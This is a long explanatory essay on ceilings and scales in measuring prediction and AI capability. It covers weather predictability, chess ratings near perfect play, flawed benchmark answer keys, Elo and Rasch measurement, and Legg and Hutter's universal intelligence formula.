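In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, however accurately its starting state is measured. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, all the halvings together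 would add only four days.

Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran high-resolution simulations from almost identical starting states and concluded that such a limit probably exists. At the time, forecasts were useful up to about ten days ahead, and they estimated that cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth would add up to five more days.

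Given these figures, we could measure skill by lead time, which is how far ahead a forecaster can look before her forecasts fall below a fixed standard. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, found that forecasts had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Lead time has the advantage that it can keep rising after the score on a single task levels off, since forecasts for next week may still be improving when forecasts for tomorrow are nearly as good as they can be. But lead time also has a ceiling, and extending it from nine days to ten may be much harder than extending it from two to three.

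AI weather models have brought forecasts closer to the limit. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2024, outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.2 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent over physics-based models on some measures.

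Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched the weather that actually followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Part of the adjustment also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, four days ahead. Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect and found that very small initial errors grew much too slowly in it. A model that lacks the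 atmosphere's fastest-growing errors is poorly suited to finding the limit those errors impose. The result weakens the case for a limit of exactly two weeks but doesn't establish a limit of thirty days.

### Perfect play

Chess has no chance or hidden information. Every position has at least one move that leads to the best result possible against perfect replies, so we can treat choosing a move as predicting one of these best moves. A player who always finds one makes no mistakes, which is the ceiling on this task.

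In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, published by Princeton CITP in January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten estimated how high a chess rating can go. He imagined a player, Alice, who makes a mistake on 1 percent of her moves, in games that last 50 moves for each side. She averages one mistake every two games, so she plays at least half of her games perfectly. In a match against God, who never errs, she scores half the points from those perfect games, assuming that they take turns with the white pieces. Even if she loses all the others, she gets at least 25 percent of the points.

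Under the Elo formula, a score of 25 percent, or odds of three to one against Alice, corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or 191 points. Her rating is therefore at most about 200 points below what Felten calls the "Rating of God". If her mistakes are independent, the maximum gap falls to 145 points, because she plays 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, of her games perfectly and is guaranteed 30 percent of the points.

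Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the "Rating of God", the chess rating of a perfect player, at around 3,600. At the time, he rated the engine Stockfish at about 3,400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500, which would let AlphaZero score 36 percent against a perfect player. Engines had been gaining about 50 points a year, so he expected their ratings to level off within a few years.

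Chess engines have since passed the estimated ceiling of 3,600. In 2025, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rate engines by their games against one another, put Stockfish at about 3,650 with 15 minutes for 40 moves. If that scale is comparable with Felten's, engines gained about 250 points in seven years, less than the 350 that his historical rate would have produced.

No engine can play better than perfectly, so either the estimate was too low or the two scales differ. Ratings have no fixed zero, and a list based only on games between engines can drift from one based on human tournaments. A correspondence chess master who commented on Felten's post already doubted that engines were close to perfection, because AlphaZero had just beaten Stockfish with a new style of play.

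The argument also has a gap, because Felten's bound concerns a match between Alice and God, but players earn ratings against many opponents. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw counts as perfect. A perfect player who chose among those moves at random might draw with opponents who would have made a losing mistake against Stockfish, and so get a lower rating than Stockfish. The highest possible rating therefore depends on who else is playing.

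Games between engines also become less useful for measuring differences in strength as the engines approach perfect play. An engine that lost 5 games out of 100 to a perfect player and drew the rest would score 47.5 percent, which would put it only 17 Elo points below. The Top Chess Engine Championship now starts its final from deliberately lopsided openings because the best engines would otherwise draw most of their games.

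The commenter suggested a more direct test. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. One could have an engine play these positions without access to those results and count its mistakes. This would measure how far the engine is from perfect play without relying on ratings, but only in endgames.

### A faulty answer key

Mistakes in the answer key also create a ceiling, one unrelated to the subject of the test. Suppose 5 percent of the answers in a key to yes-or-no questions are wrong, and no one can tell which. A forecaster who knows every true answer and gives it a probability of 99.9 percent will average 0.50 bits of loss per question. A more cautious forecaster who gives each true answer only 90 percent will average 0.31. The best possible average is 0.29, for a forecast of 95 percent. The first forecaster is closest to the truth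 on every question but gets the worst score of the three, because forecasts are scored against the key.

If 5 percent of the answers in a test's key are wrong, someone with perfect knowledge scores 95 percent when each answer is marked right or wrong. To score higher, she would have to reproduce some of the examiner's mistakes.

Flawed tests can lower a benchmark's ceiling, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Automated tests decide whether a system's code solves each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A programmer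 who solved every problem correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score 83.6 percent.

This ceiling is rough, because some correct solutions may pass a flawed test by luck and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution can reproduce the incidental details that a flawed test requires, which a model that works out its own solution can't do. A score well above 84 percent may therefore reflect memorization instead of skill. In September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

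Epoch also had to correct its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with the hardest in Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch published a corrected set that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of it, so faulty problems had little effect on scores. They matter much more once systems can solve nearly all the other problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

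### Telling forecasters apart near the ceiling

Even with a perfect answer key, a task gets worse at ranking forecasters as they approach its ceiling. If one forecaster always gives the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time a 0.70 chance of heads, and another always gives it 0.69, the second has an excess loss of only 0.00034 bits per toss.

Luck changes the score on each toss by much more than the average advantage of 0.00034 bits. The first forecaster scores 0.021 bits better than the second on each head and 0.047 bits worse on each tail. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.031 bits per toss, about 90 times the average advantage. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of tosses, so the advantage reaches two standard errors only after (2 × 0.0312 / 0.00034)², or about 34,000 tosses. Even then, the measured advantage will fall short of two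 standard errors half the time. Collecting 34,000 daily rain forecasts would take 93 years.

For small gaps on a coin with probability *p*, the required number of tosses is approximately

16*p*(1 − *p*) / (gap)².

It takes about 350 coin tosses to distinguish a forecast of 0.70 from one of 0.60, but over three million to distinguish 0.70 from 0.699. As the gap between forecasts narrows, the excess loss shrinks with the square of the gap while the noise shrinks only in proportion to it, so the excess loss becomes harder to detect.

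Right-or-wrong benchmarks have a similar limitation. If two systems solve 97 and 98 percent of some large class of problems, and their failures are independent, it takes nearly 2,000 problems for the difference between their scores to reach two standard errors. Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each one changes the score by 2.3 percentage points.

A task is saturated once the leading systems score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer rank them. If the ceiling has been estimated correctly, these systems are about as good at that task as anything could be with the same inputs. But flat scores on one task don't show that the systems have stopped improving. Two systems might score equally on predicting tomorrow's rain and very differently on next week's, and a system that solves all 43 problems on a test may or may not be able to solve a 44th. Saturation also doesn't show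 that the task was a good measure of anything other than skill at that task.

Scores can level off before a task is saturated. Every predictor we can run on the cipher stream scores about as it would on a fair coin, so we might mistake the limits of our computers for chance in the source if we looked only at the scores. The safest check is to change the task, for example by giving the systems more information or more time, and see whether the scores differ.

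### Do limits on prediction limit intelligence?

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, argued in a 2016 response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that limits on prediction are also limits on intelligence. The early preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes his argument at length.

Intelligent decisions depend on predicting their consequences. Exact prediction would require simulating the world in full, and the computation required grows exponentially with the complexity of the system. People and machines therefore use simplified models, but every simplification introduces errors, which accumulate as the forecast looks further ahead. Past some point, the forecast is too uncertain for more computing power to help. Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, just as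 there is a limit to how precisely a machine tool can cut.

Lawrence has since looked for a more fundamental version. In a March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, he compared today's promises of a superintelligence singularity with the perpetual motion cars promised in 1925, and asked whether the same kind of impossibility rules out both. The second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has proved a corresponding law for intelligence. His essay *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) starts from Laplace's imaginary intellect, which predicts everything from the laws of nature, complete data and unlimited computation. Lawrence asks whether proving that any of the three is irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to it, would yield an impossibility theorem for such intelligences, and says he doesn't know.

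An impossibility theorem of that kind might not constrain real machines much. The second law sets a maximum efficiency for heat engines, but early steam engines were so far below it that engineers could improve them for more than a century. Lawrence himself notes that the known thermodynamic limits on information seem significant for biochemistry but have little effect at everyday scales.

The main reply came from the researcher Kaj Sotala, who accepts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has real limits but denies that people must be close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on a limited supply of energy and send signals through slow, unreliable neurons. It would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped us just where more intelligence ceases to be useful.

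Sotala's evidence comes mostly from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events. In the first year, the best participants, whom the organizers called superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.5. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala thinks it unlikely that they considered vastly more factors. If he is right, tripling the lead time did not require an exponential increase in effort.

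The comparison shows that most forecasters are well below the ceiling, but not how far the superforecasters are from it. Their average score improved to 0.07 in the second year, but that figure is hard to interpret because the questions had changed and may have been easier. According to a book about the project, accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. It could be that such events can't be predicted any better, or only that the people who have tried so far couldn't do it.

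Sotala has two further arguments that don't depend on the tournament. The first is that a field's predictability depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. The second is that an agent can succeed without foreseeing everything. A chess master can't calculate a whole game from the first move, but she beats a novice by responding better to each position as it arises. A limit on long-range forecasts therefore restricts grand plans much more than it restricts an agent that can keep revising its plans.

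The early preprint's abstract went further, claiming that the limits of prediction hardly set a meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities in practice, and that AI systems might plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. The revised manuscript's abstract omits both claims and says only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. The evidence supports this weaker claim better, because the distance to a ceiling doesn't show how quickly anyone will approach it.

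Lawrence agreed with Bostrom that intelligence would probably level off far above the present human level, though he doubted that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested. The remaining question is how far above human level the ceiling lies, and the answer varies from task to task. Anyone who can count heads soon gets close to the ceiling on the bent coin. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, and he could expect less than 2 percent of the points against a player rated 3,600. Nobody has even that rough an estimate for AI research, the task on which takeoff models depend.

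## Is one point of score always the same amount of ability?

Suppose one system's success rate on a set of problems rises from 50 to 60 percent, and another's rises from 90 to 99 percent. The first system gained 10 percentage points and the second only 9, but the first now makes 20 percent fewer errors and the second 90 percent fewer. The first system's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose from 1 to 1.5 and the second's from 9 to 99, so their log-odds (the natural logarithms of these numbers) rose by 0.41 and 2.40. The second improvement is therefore slightly smaller than the first in percentage points, but nearly six times as large in log-odds.

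All these calculations are correct, and each is useful for something. If the systems sort parcels, the gain in percentage points is the number of extra parcels per hundred that reach the right address. If they do ten-step jobs that a single mistake ruins, the first system's rate of finished jobs rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and the second's from 35 to 90 percent. To say how much ability each system gained, we have to specify what the ability is for.

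The measures all rank 99 percent above 90, 90 above 60, and 60 above 50. A monotone rescaling changes the numbers, and possibly the gaps between them, but keeps their order. Whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend entirely on which rescaling we choose.

### Elo and its exponential

In January 2018, Ed Felten published a graph of chess computers' Elo ratings since the 1980s on the CITP blog. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. Felten used the graph to question I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its designs. Felten modeled this by making the growth rate of intelligence proportional to the logarithm of intelligence.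 Intelligence then grows over time *T* roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential improvement in quality. In his follow-up for Princeton CITP, Felten agreed that neither description is mathematically better. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, so a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64 percent of the available game points. Exponentiating every rating gives a scale that Felten called ExpElo, which makes the same predictions from the ratio of the two ratings.

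Three players rated 2000, 2400 and 2800 in Elo have ExpElo scores of 100,000, one million and ten million, found by dividing each rating by 400 and raising 10 to that power. A gap of 400 Elo points is the same as a tenfold gap in ExpElo, and on either scale the stronger player should score 91 percent against the weaker one. No game could therefore show that one scale is right and the other wrong. Yet if an engine gains 50 Elo points a year, its growth is linear in Elo but exponential in ExpElo, where its score rises by a third every year and doubles every 2.4 years.

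Felten's growth model has the same ambiguity. If we exponentiate its *T* log *T*, we get *T* to the power *T*, which eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential. The same machines would appear on the same dates, but one graph would look almost straight and the other would rise ever more steeply.

Felten argued that Elo is the natural scale for chess. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate about AI, and chess officials adopted it. The US Chess Federation uses it to divide players into 200-point classes, such as expert and master. Felten saw no reason to switch scales just because the players were now computers. But the classes are weak evidence for his view, because the officials were dividing a scale they already used, and equal widths were the obvious choice.

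A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only put players in order, so any number we attach to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is not evidence of a general trend. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. With an error rate we know what to count, but not whether to treat a drop from 10 percent to 1 percent as a gain of nine points or a tenfold improvement.

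### What could give a scale equal units

Game results contain more information than a ranking. The model behind Elo, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each player a positive number called strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. This gives a testable prediction. If A beats B twice for every loss, and B beats C three times for every loss, then A should beat C six times for every loss. The prediction would fail badly for three rock, paper, scissors players who each always make a different choice, because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors.

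Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, credits Toby Ord with pointing out to him that these strengths can form a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles her odds against every opponent.

Even this doesn't settle Felten's dispute, because anyone can take the logarithm of a strength and get an Elo rating back. Luce and Narens (1983) make the general point that when two factors multiply, as in the usual formulas of physics, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. They call the sum equally satisfactory and say that physicists use the product by convention. So if chess results fit the model perfectly, going from 2000 to 2400 has the same effect on a player's odds as going from 2400 to 2800, but we can't conclude that these steps are equal differences instead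 of equal ratios. Whether the growth was linear or exponential depends on which they are.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a similar model for tests in 1960, with the question as the opponent:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

In this model, an increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Improving from 50 to 60 percent multiplied the odds by 1.5, and improving from 90 to 99 percent multiplied them by 11. Suppose both systems had started at 10 percent on some harder problems. If Rasch's model is right, the first should now solve 14 percent of them and the second 55 percent. If predictions like this hold at every level of difficulty, we have good reason to say that the second system improved more.

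Some questions separate strong and weak candidates more sharply than others, so many models give each question or test its own slope. The same gain in ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by different factors on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such model, which is used for Epoch AI's capability index.

The shape of the curve, or link function, also affects the units. Rasch used the logistic curve, which makes our second improvement 5.9 times the first. The cumulative normal curve looks similar but makes it only 4.1 times. Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. According to Lewis, chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves differ mostly at the extremes, where AI benchmarks have little reliable data.

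### Getting intervals from order

Weight has equal units because we can add weights together. If we press two lumps of clay into one, the new lump weighs as much as the two did separately. There is no obvious way to add two people's abilities, but *Fundamental Measurement*, a note on Rasch's model, suggests a method. Two people answer the same question independently, and try again until they agree. Their log-odds of being right when they agree are the sum of their separate log-odds, so two people who are each right 60 percent of the time will be right 69 percent of the time when they agree. But two people who are each right 40 percent of the time will be right only 31 percent of the time when they agree, so this kind of addition can, strangely, make a pair less able than either member.

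In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a quantity can be measured in equal units even if it can't be physically added. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies when an outcome depends on two things, such as a person's ability and the easiness of a question. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, describe the problem as finding a monotone rescaling that makes every entry in a table the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. If such a rescaling exists, and some technical conditions hold, ability and easiness share an interval scale.

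The invented table below gives the percentage of correct answers for three people on three types of question. No such rescaling exists for it.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Ben | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Cal | 60 | 70 | 90 |

The scores are perfectly ordered, since Cal does best on every type of question, Ann does worst, and all three find the easy questions easiest. If Ann is answering hard questions, switching her to medium ones raises the score more than replacing her with Ben, because she gets 35 percent on medium questions and he gets 30 percent on hard ones. If Ben is answering medium questions, switching him to easy ones raises the score more than replacing him with Cal, because Ben gets 75 percent on easy questions and Cal gets 70 percent on medium ones.

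If ability and easiness added up, making the questions easier twice would raise the score more than replacing the person twice, so Ann would do better on the easy questions than Cal does on the hard ones. But she gets 50 percent and he gets 60, so the table fails this test, which is called double cancellation. The test uses only the order of the entries, so no monotone rescaling can make the table pass. We can therefore learn more from order than Liedes allowed, provided we have the order of every combination of person and question, not just of people.

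Perline and colleagues compared Rasch's model with this approach using the records of 490 released convicts, scored on nine yes-or-no items such as employment and earlier convictions. One program assumed Rasch's curve, and another found the monotone rescaling that came closest to making the table additive. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.997. With only eight score groups, this is limited evidence that the methods agree, because any two steadily rising series tend to correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 have a correlation of 0.98 with their own squares. The data also failed a stricter test, since the difficulty of six of the nine items varied between low and high scorers, which Rasch's model doesn't allow.

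### Is ability a quantity at all?

In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), the psychologist Joel Michell accused psychometricians, who study psychological tests, of assuming that abilities are quantities without seriously testing that assumption, and of disguising the omission. Abilities could have an order without being quantities. For example, we might agree that one apology was more sincere than another without supposing that it was 1.4 times as sincere.

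The main reply came from Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They agree with Michell about researchers who add up the correct answers and call the total a measurement. But they defend item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, because these models make predictions and psychometricians regularly reject them when the data don't fit. Such a test checks the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with other assumptions, such as that all the answers depend on a single ability and that the curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no science can test a hypothesis on its own.

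They also deny that a real quantity has to pass tests like double cancellation. Very intelligent people might get a question wrong because they think of a more complicated answer than the one in the key. The question could still help measure intelligence, but the effects of ability and easiness would no longer be additive. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If ability can be a quantity whether or not the table is additive, it is unclear what result would count against the hypothesis.

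In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell answered that the textbooks he had checked never blamed a poor fit on the assumption that ability is a quantity. Test designers also discard questions that don't fit, so a good fit partly reflects which questions they kept. And a model can fit even when the theory behind the questions only ranks levels of ability. For example, researchers have found that Rasch's model fits answers to questions based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which is not quantitative.

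Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that the distances in Rasch's model would vanish if measurement were perfect. Without any source of error, each person would answer every question up to some level of difficulty and fail all the harder ones. We could rank the people and the questions, but we couldn't tell how far apart they were, because the model derives distances from the way people's chances of success fall gradually as questions get harder. Michell compares this to seeing planets around a star through a haze and finding them gone when the haze clears.

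Lewis suggests that we may learn more about people's ability from a question they have some chance of getting right or wrong than from one with a strict cutoff, so removing the variation might not improve the measurement. This holds only if the variation comes from ability and not from noise.

In one way, this is easier to investigate with AI systems. Perline and colleagues point out that we can't estimate a person's chance of success by asking her the same question repeatedly, because her answers wouldn't be independent. We can reset a language model and ask it the same question a thousand times. But we can also change how much randomness we use in generating its answers. With the randomness turned off, it will usually give the same answer every time, so its success rate on each question will be 0 or 100 percent, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A unit of ability shouldn't depend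 on that setting.

Michell also wants a theory that explains why one question requires twice as much ability as another. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, offers something like this for a test in which language models continue sequences. An item's difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe its rule to a reference language model, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to carry out that rule. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the search for the answer. The designer can estimate difficulty before anyone solves the item, so the units don't come from the scores of the systems under test. The estimates predicted the results fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success across twelve models.

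Hernández-Orallo describes the result as a ratio scale of ability, measured in bits. But a 40-bit item is twice as difficult as a 20-bit item if we count bits, and about a million times as difficult if we count search steps. The theory relates the two scales, but we still have to choose between them, as with Elo and ExpElo.

### Bits of code and units of ability

Log loss doesn't have this problem if we use it only to measure code length. If we put two files end to end, their lengths add up, just as weights do. A file of length zero is empty, and a file of 200 bits is twice as long as one of 100.

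Bits do not work well as units of ability. Blind guessing at English text takes 4.75 bits per character, and a forecaster can save about 0.7 of those bits by using a table of how common each character is, without knowing any words. That saving is larger than the gap between the 1.25 bits of Cover and King's gambling method and Shannon's lower bound of about 0.6. If equal savings were equal gains in ability, learning that E is common and Z is rare would be a bigger gain than improving from the gamblers' score to Shannon's lower bound.

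We could also raise 2 to the power of the loss in bits, which gives a number called perplexity. A loss of 3 bits is equivalent to choosing among 8 equally likely possibilities, 2 bits to choosing among 4, and 1 bit to choosing among 2. Going from 3 bits to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 2 to 1 if we measure in bits, but twice as large if we measure in perplexity. The forecasts are the same whichever scale we use, and perplexity is to log loss roughly what ExpElo is to Elo.

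Lewis compares prediction scores with reaction times. Someone who answers in half the time is twice as fast, but nobody thinks they are twice as intelligent, even though fast people tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests. Similarly, going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a bigger step in learning a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000. The word count is therefore a poor scale of how well someone knows the language, even though it is a ratio scale of words.

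This objection remains even if a test fits Rasch's model perfectly. Its units would then be log-odds of answering that kind of question correctly, and equal gains in those log-odds might not be equal gains in mathematical ability. The gap between what is measured and the ability itself is small for chess, because being good at chess mostly means winning games, but it could be very large for AI research.

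### What survives every rescaling

Imagine a series of predictors whose excess loss halves every year. We can describe the same four predictors in several ways.

| Year | Excess loss (bits) | Bits saved since year 0 | Number of halvings | 1 / excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 | 10 |

Progress is slowing down if we count the bits saved, steady if we count halvings, and exponential if we use the last column. A monotone rescaling can therefore change the curvature of the graph, so whether progress has accelerated depends on the scale. Doubling times also depend on the scale. The last column doubles every year, while the number of halvings takes one year to go from 1 to 2 and would take another two to reach 4.

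Changing the scale can turn even growth to infinity by a fixed date into steady growth, while keeping all the values in the same order. For example, a quantity that grows as 1/(10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, becomes infinite after ten years. If we replace each value *x* with −1/*x*, the order stays the same, but the new quantity is *t* − 10, which rises in a straight line.

Rescaling scores can also change which group has the higher average. Suppose one laboratory's two systems score 2 and 8, and another's score 4 and 5. The first laboratory has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if we take base-2 logarithms of the scores, the second has the higher average, 2.16 against 2.

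Changing the scale does not change the order of the systems or the date on which a system first crosses a fixed level. Whichever column of the table we use, the predictor of year 2 was the first with an excess loss as low as 0.2 bits. We can therefore also measure one laboratory's lead over another in months. If the second laboratory used to reach each level eight months after the first and now does so twelve months after, it has fallen further behind on every scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends using ordinary benchmarks for rough rankings and milestones, but not for interpreting the slopes of graphs or extending trends.

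An acceleration is sometimes harder to attribute to the scale. Suppose two laboratories at different levels both start to improve faster on the same day. We could stretch part of the scale to straighten the leader's graph, but the other laboratory's graph would then bend when it reached that part later. No single rescaling makes both graphs straight. As with Ann, Ben and Cal, we learn more about the units from a comparison than from a single curve.

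### What fewer errors are worth

The value of an AI system may not follow any of these scales. In a later post on Freedom to Tinker, Felten considered tasks such as facial recognition, in which a system is either right or wrong. He assumed that the AI's error rate falls exponentially, that the human error rate stays the same, and that a right answer is worth more than a wrong one. In his model, people do the task until the AI becomes better at it, and then the AI takes over.

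Suppose people make mistakes 5 percent of the time, and an AI system starts at 40 percent and halves its error rate every year. It takes three years to reach 5 percent and adds no value in that time. In the fourth year its error rate falls to 2.5 percent, which adds half of all the value it could ever add by making fewer mistakes. The fifth year adds another quarter. On a graph covering several decades, the value would look like a single sudden step, even though the error rate halved every year.

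Felten acknowledged that this model is too simple. A better solution to one task might make other tasks possible, or people might use something more because it had improved. The model also leaves out cost. A system that makes twice as many mistakes as a person may still be worth using if it costs a thousandth as much. In that case, its value would start to rise before it reached human accuracy.

The most valuable improvements can also come at different points on the scale for different tasks. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that gives the right commands 99 percent of the time is useless, so the last fraction of a percent may be what matters. But a system that is right about one new theory in a hundred could be extremely valuable if someone can check the other ninety-nine with little effort.

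## Which prediction tasks should count?

Suppose we test two predictors on simple repeating patterns and on English text. Predictor A loses an average of 0.2 bits per symbol on the patterns and 0.9 on the text. Predictor B loses 0.5 bits on both.

| Predictor | Patterns | Text | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

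B does better if both tasks count equally, but A does better if the patterns count for 70 percent. The order flips when the patterns' share passes four sevenths, or about 57 percent. We can't determine which average to use by collecting more data.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. If we report the loss on text per word instead of per character, and a word averages five characters, A's loss on text becomes 4.5 bits and B's becomes 2.5. Text then counts five times as much, and the equal-weight averages become 2.35 bits for A and 1.5 for B. The ranking of two predictors is the same under every choice of weights only when one does at least as well as the other on every task.

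If a test includes every possible sequence of binary digits and weights them equally, no predictor can average less than one bit per digit, and always saying 50 percent is the best strategy. This is because, whatever a predictor has seen so far, half of the sequences that fit continue with a 0 and half with a 1. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved a related "no free lunch" result for agents that act as well as predict, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). A useful test has to favour sequences with some structure, so someone has to decide which kinds of structure to favour.

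### Every computable environment

The most ambitious answer is to include every task that a computer could set, but to give simple tasks more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

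Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score. The agent, *π*, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. The environment, *μ*, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The agent and the environment take turns, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward. The set *E* contains every environment that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. These programs run on a computer called the reference machine.

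In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, but a good agent would change its guess if they turned out to be biased. Predicting a sequence fits the same framework, with a reward for each correct guess.

The cap on total reward keeps the values finite, but it affects how much early success counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 in almost every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Under the cap, no environment can give a reward of 1 every round forever, so each environment's reward scheme determines the balance between early and late rewards.

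Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's mixture of hypotheses. If a coin game takes 20 bits to describe and chess takes 1,000, the coin game counts 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simple rules.

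The formula ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have worked well scores higher.

However, nobody can compute Υ. The halting problem, which prevents us from computing Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, also rules out a general method for finding *K*, and the sum has infinitely many terms. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness. A sequence can pass every statistical check we have and still contain a hidden pattern, so it would be a mistake to define randomness as passing those checks.

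The weights are a more serious problem for modeling takeoff. They add up to at most one, so a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's Υ. An AI laboratory presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so two agents could differ enormously at AI research and have nearly the same score.

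### The choice of reference machine

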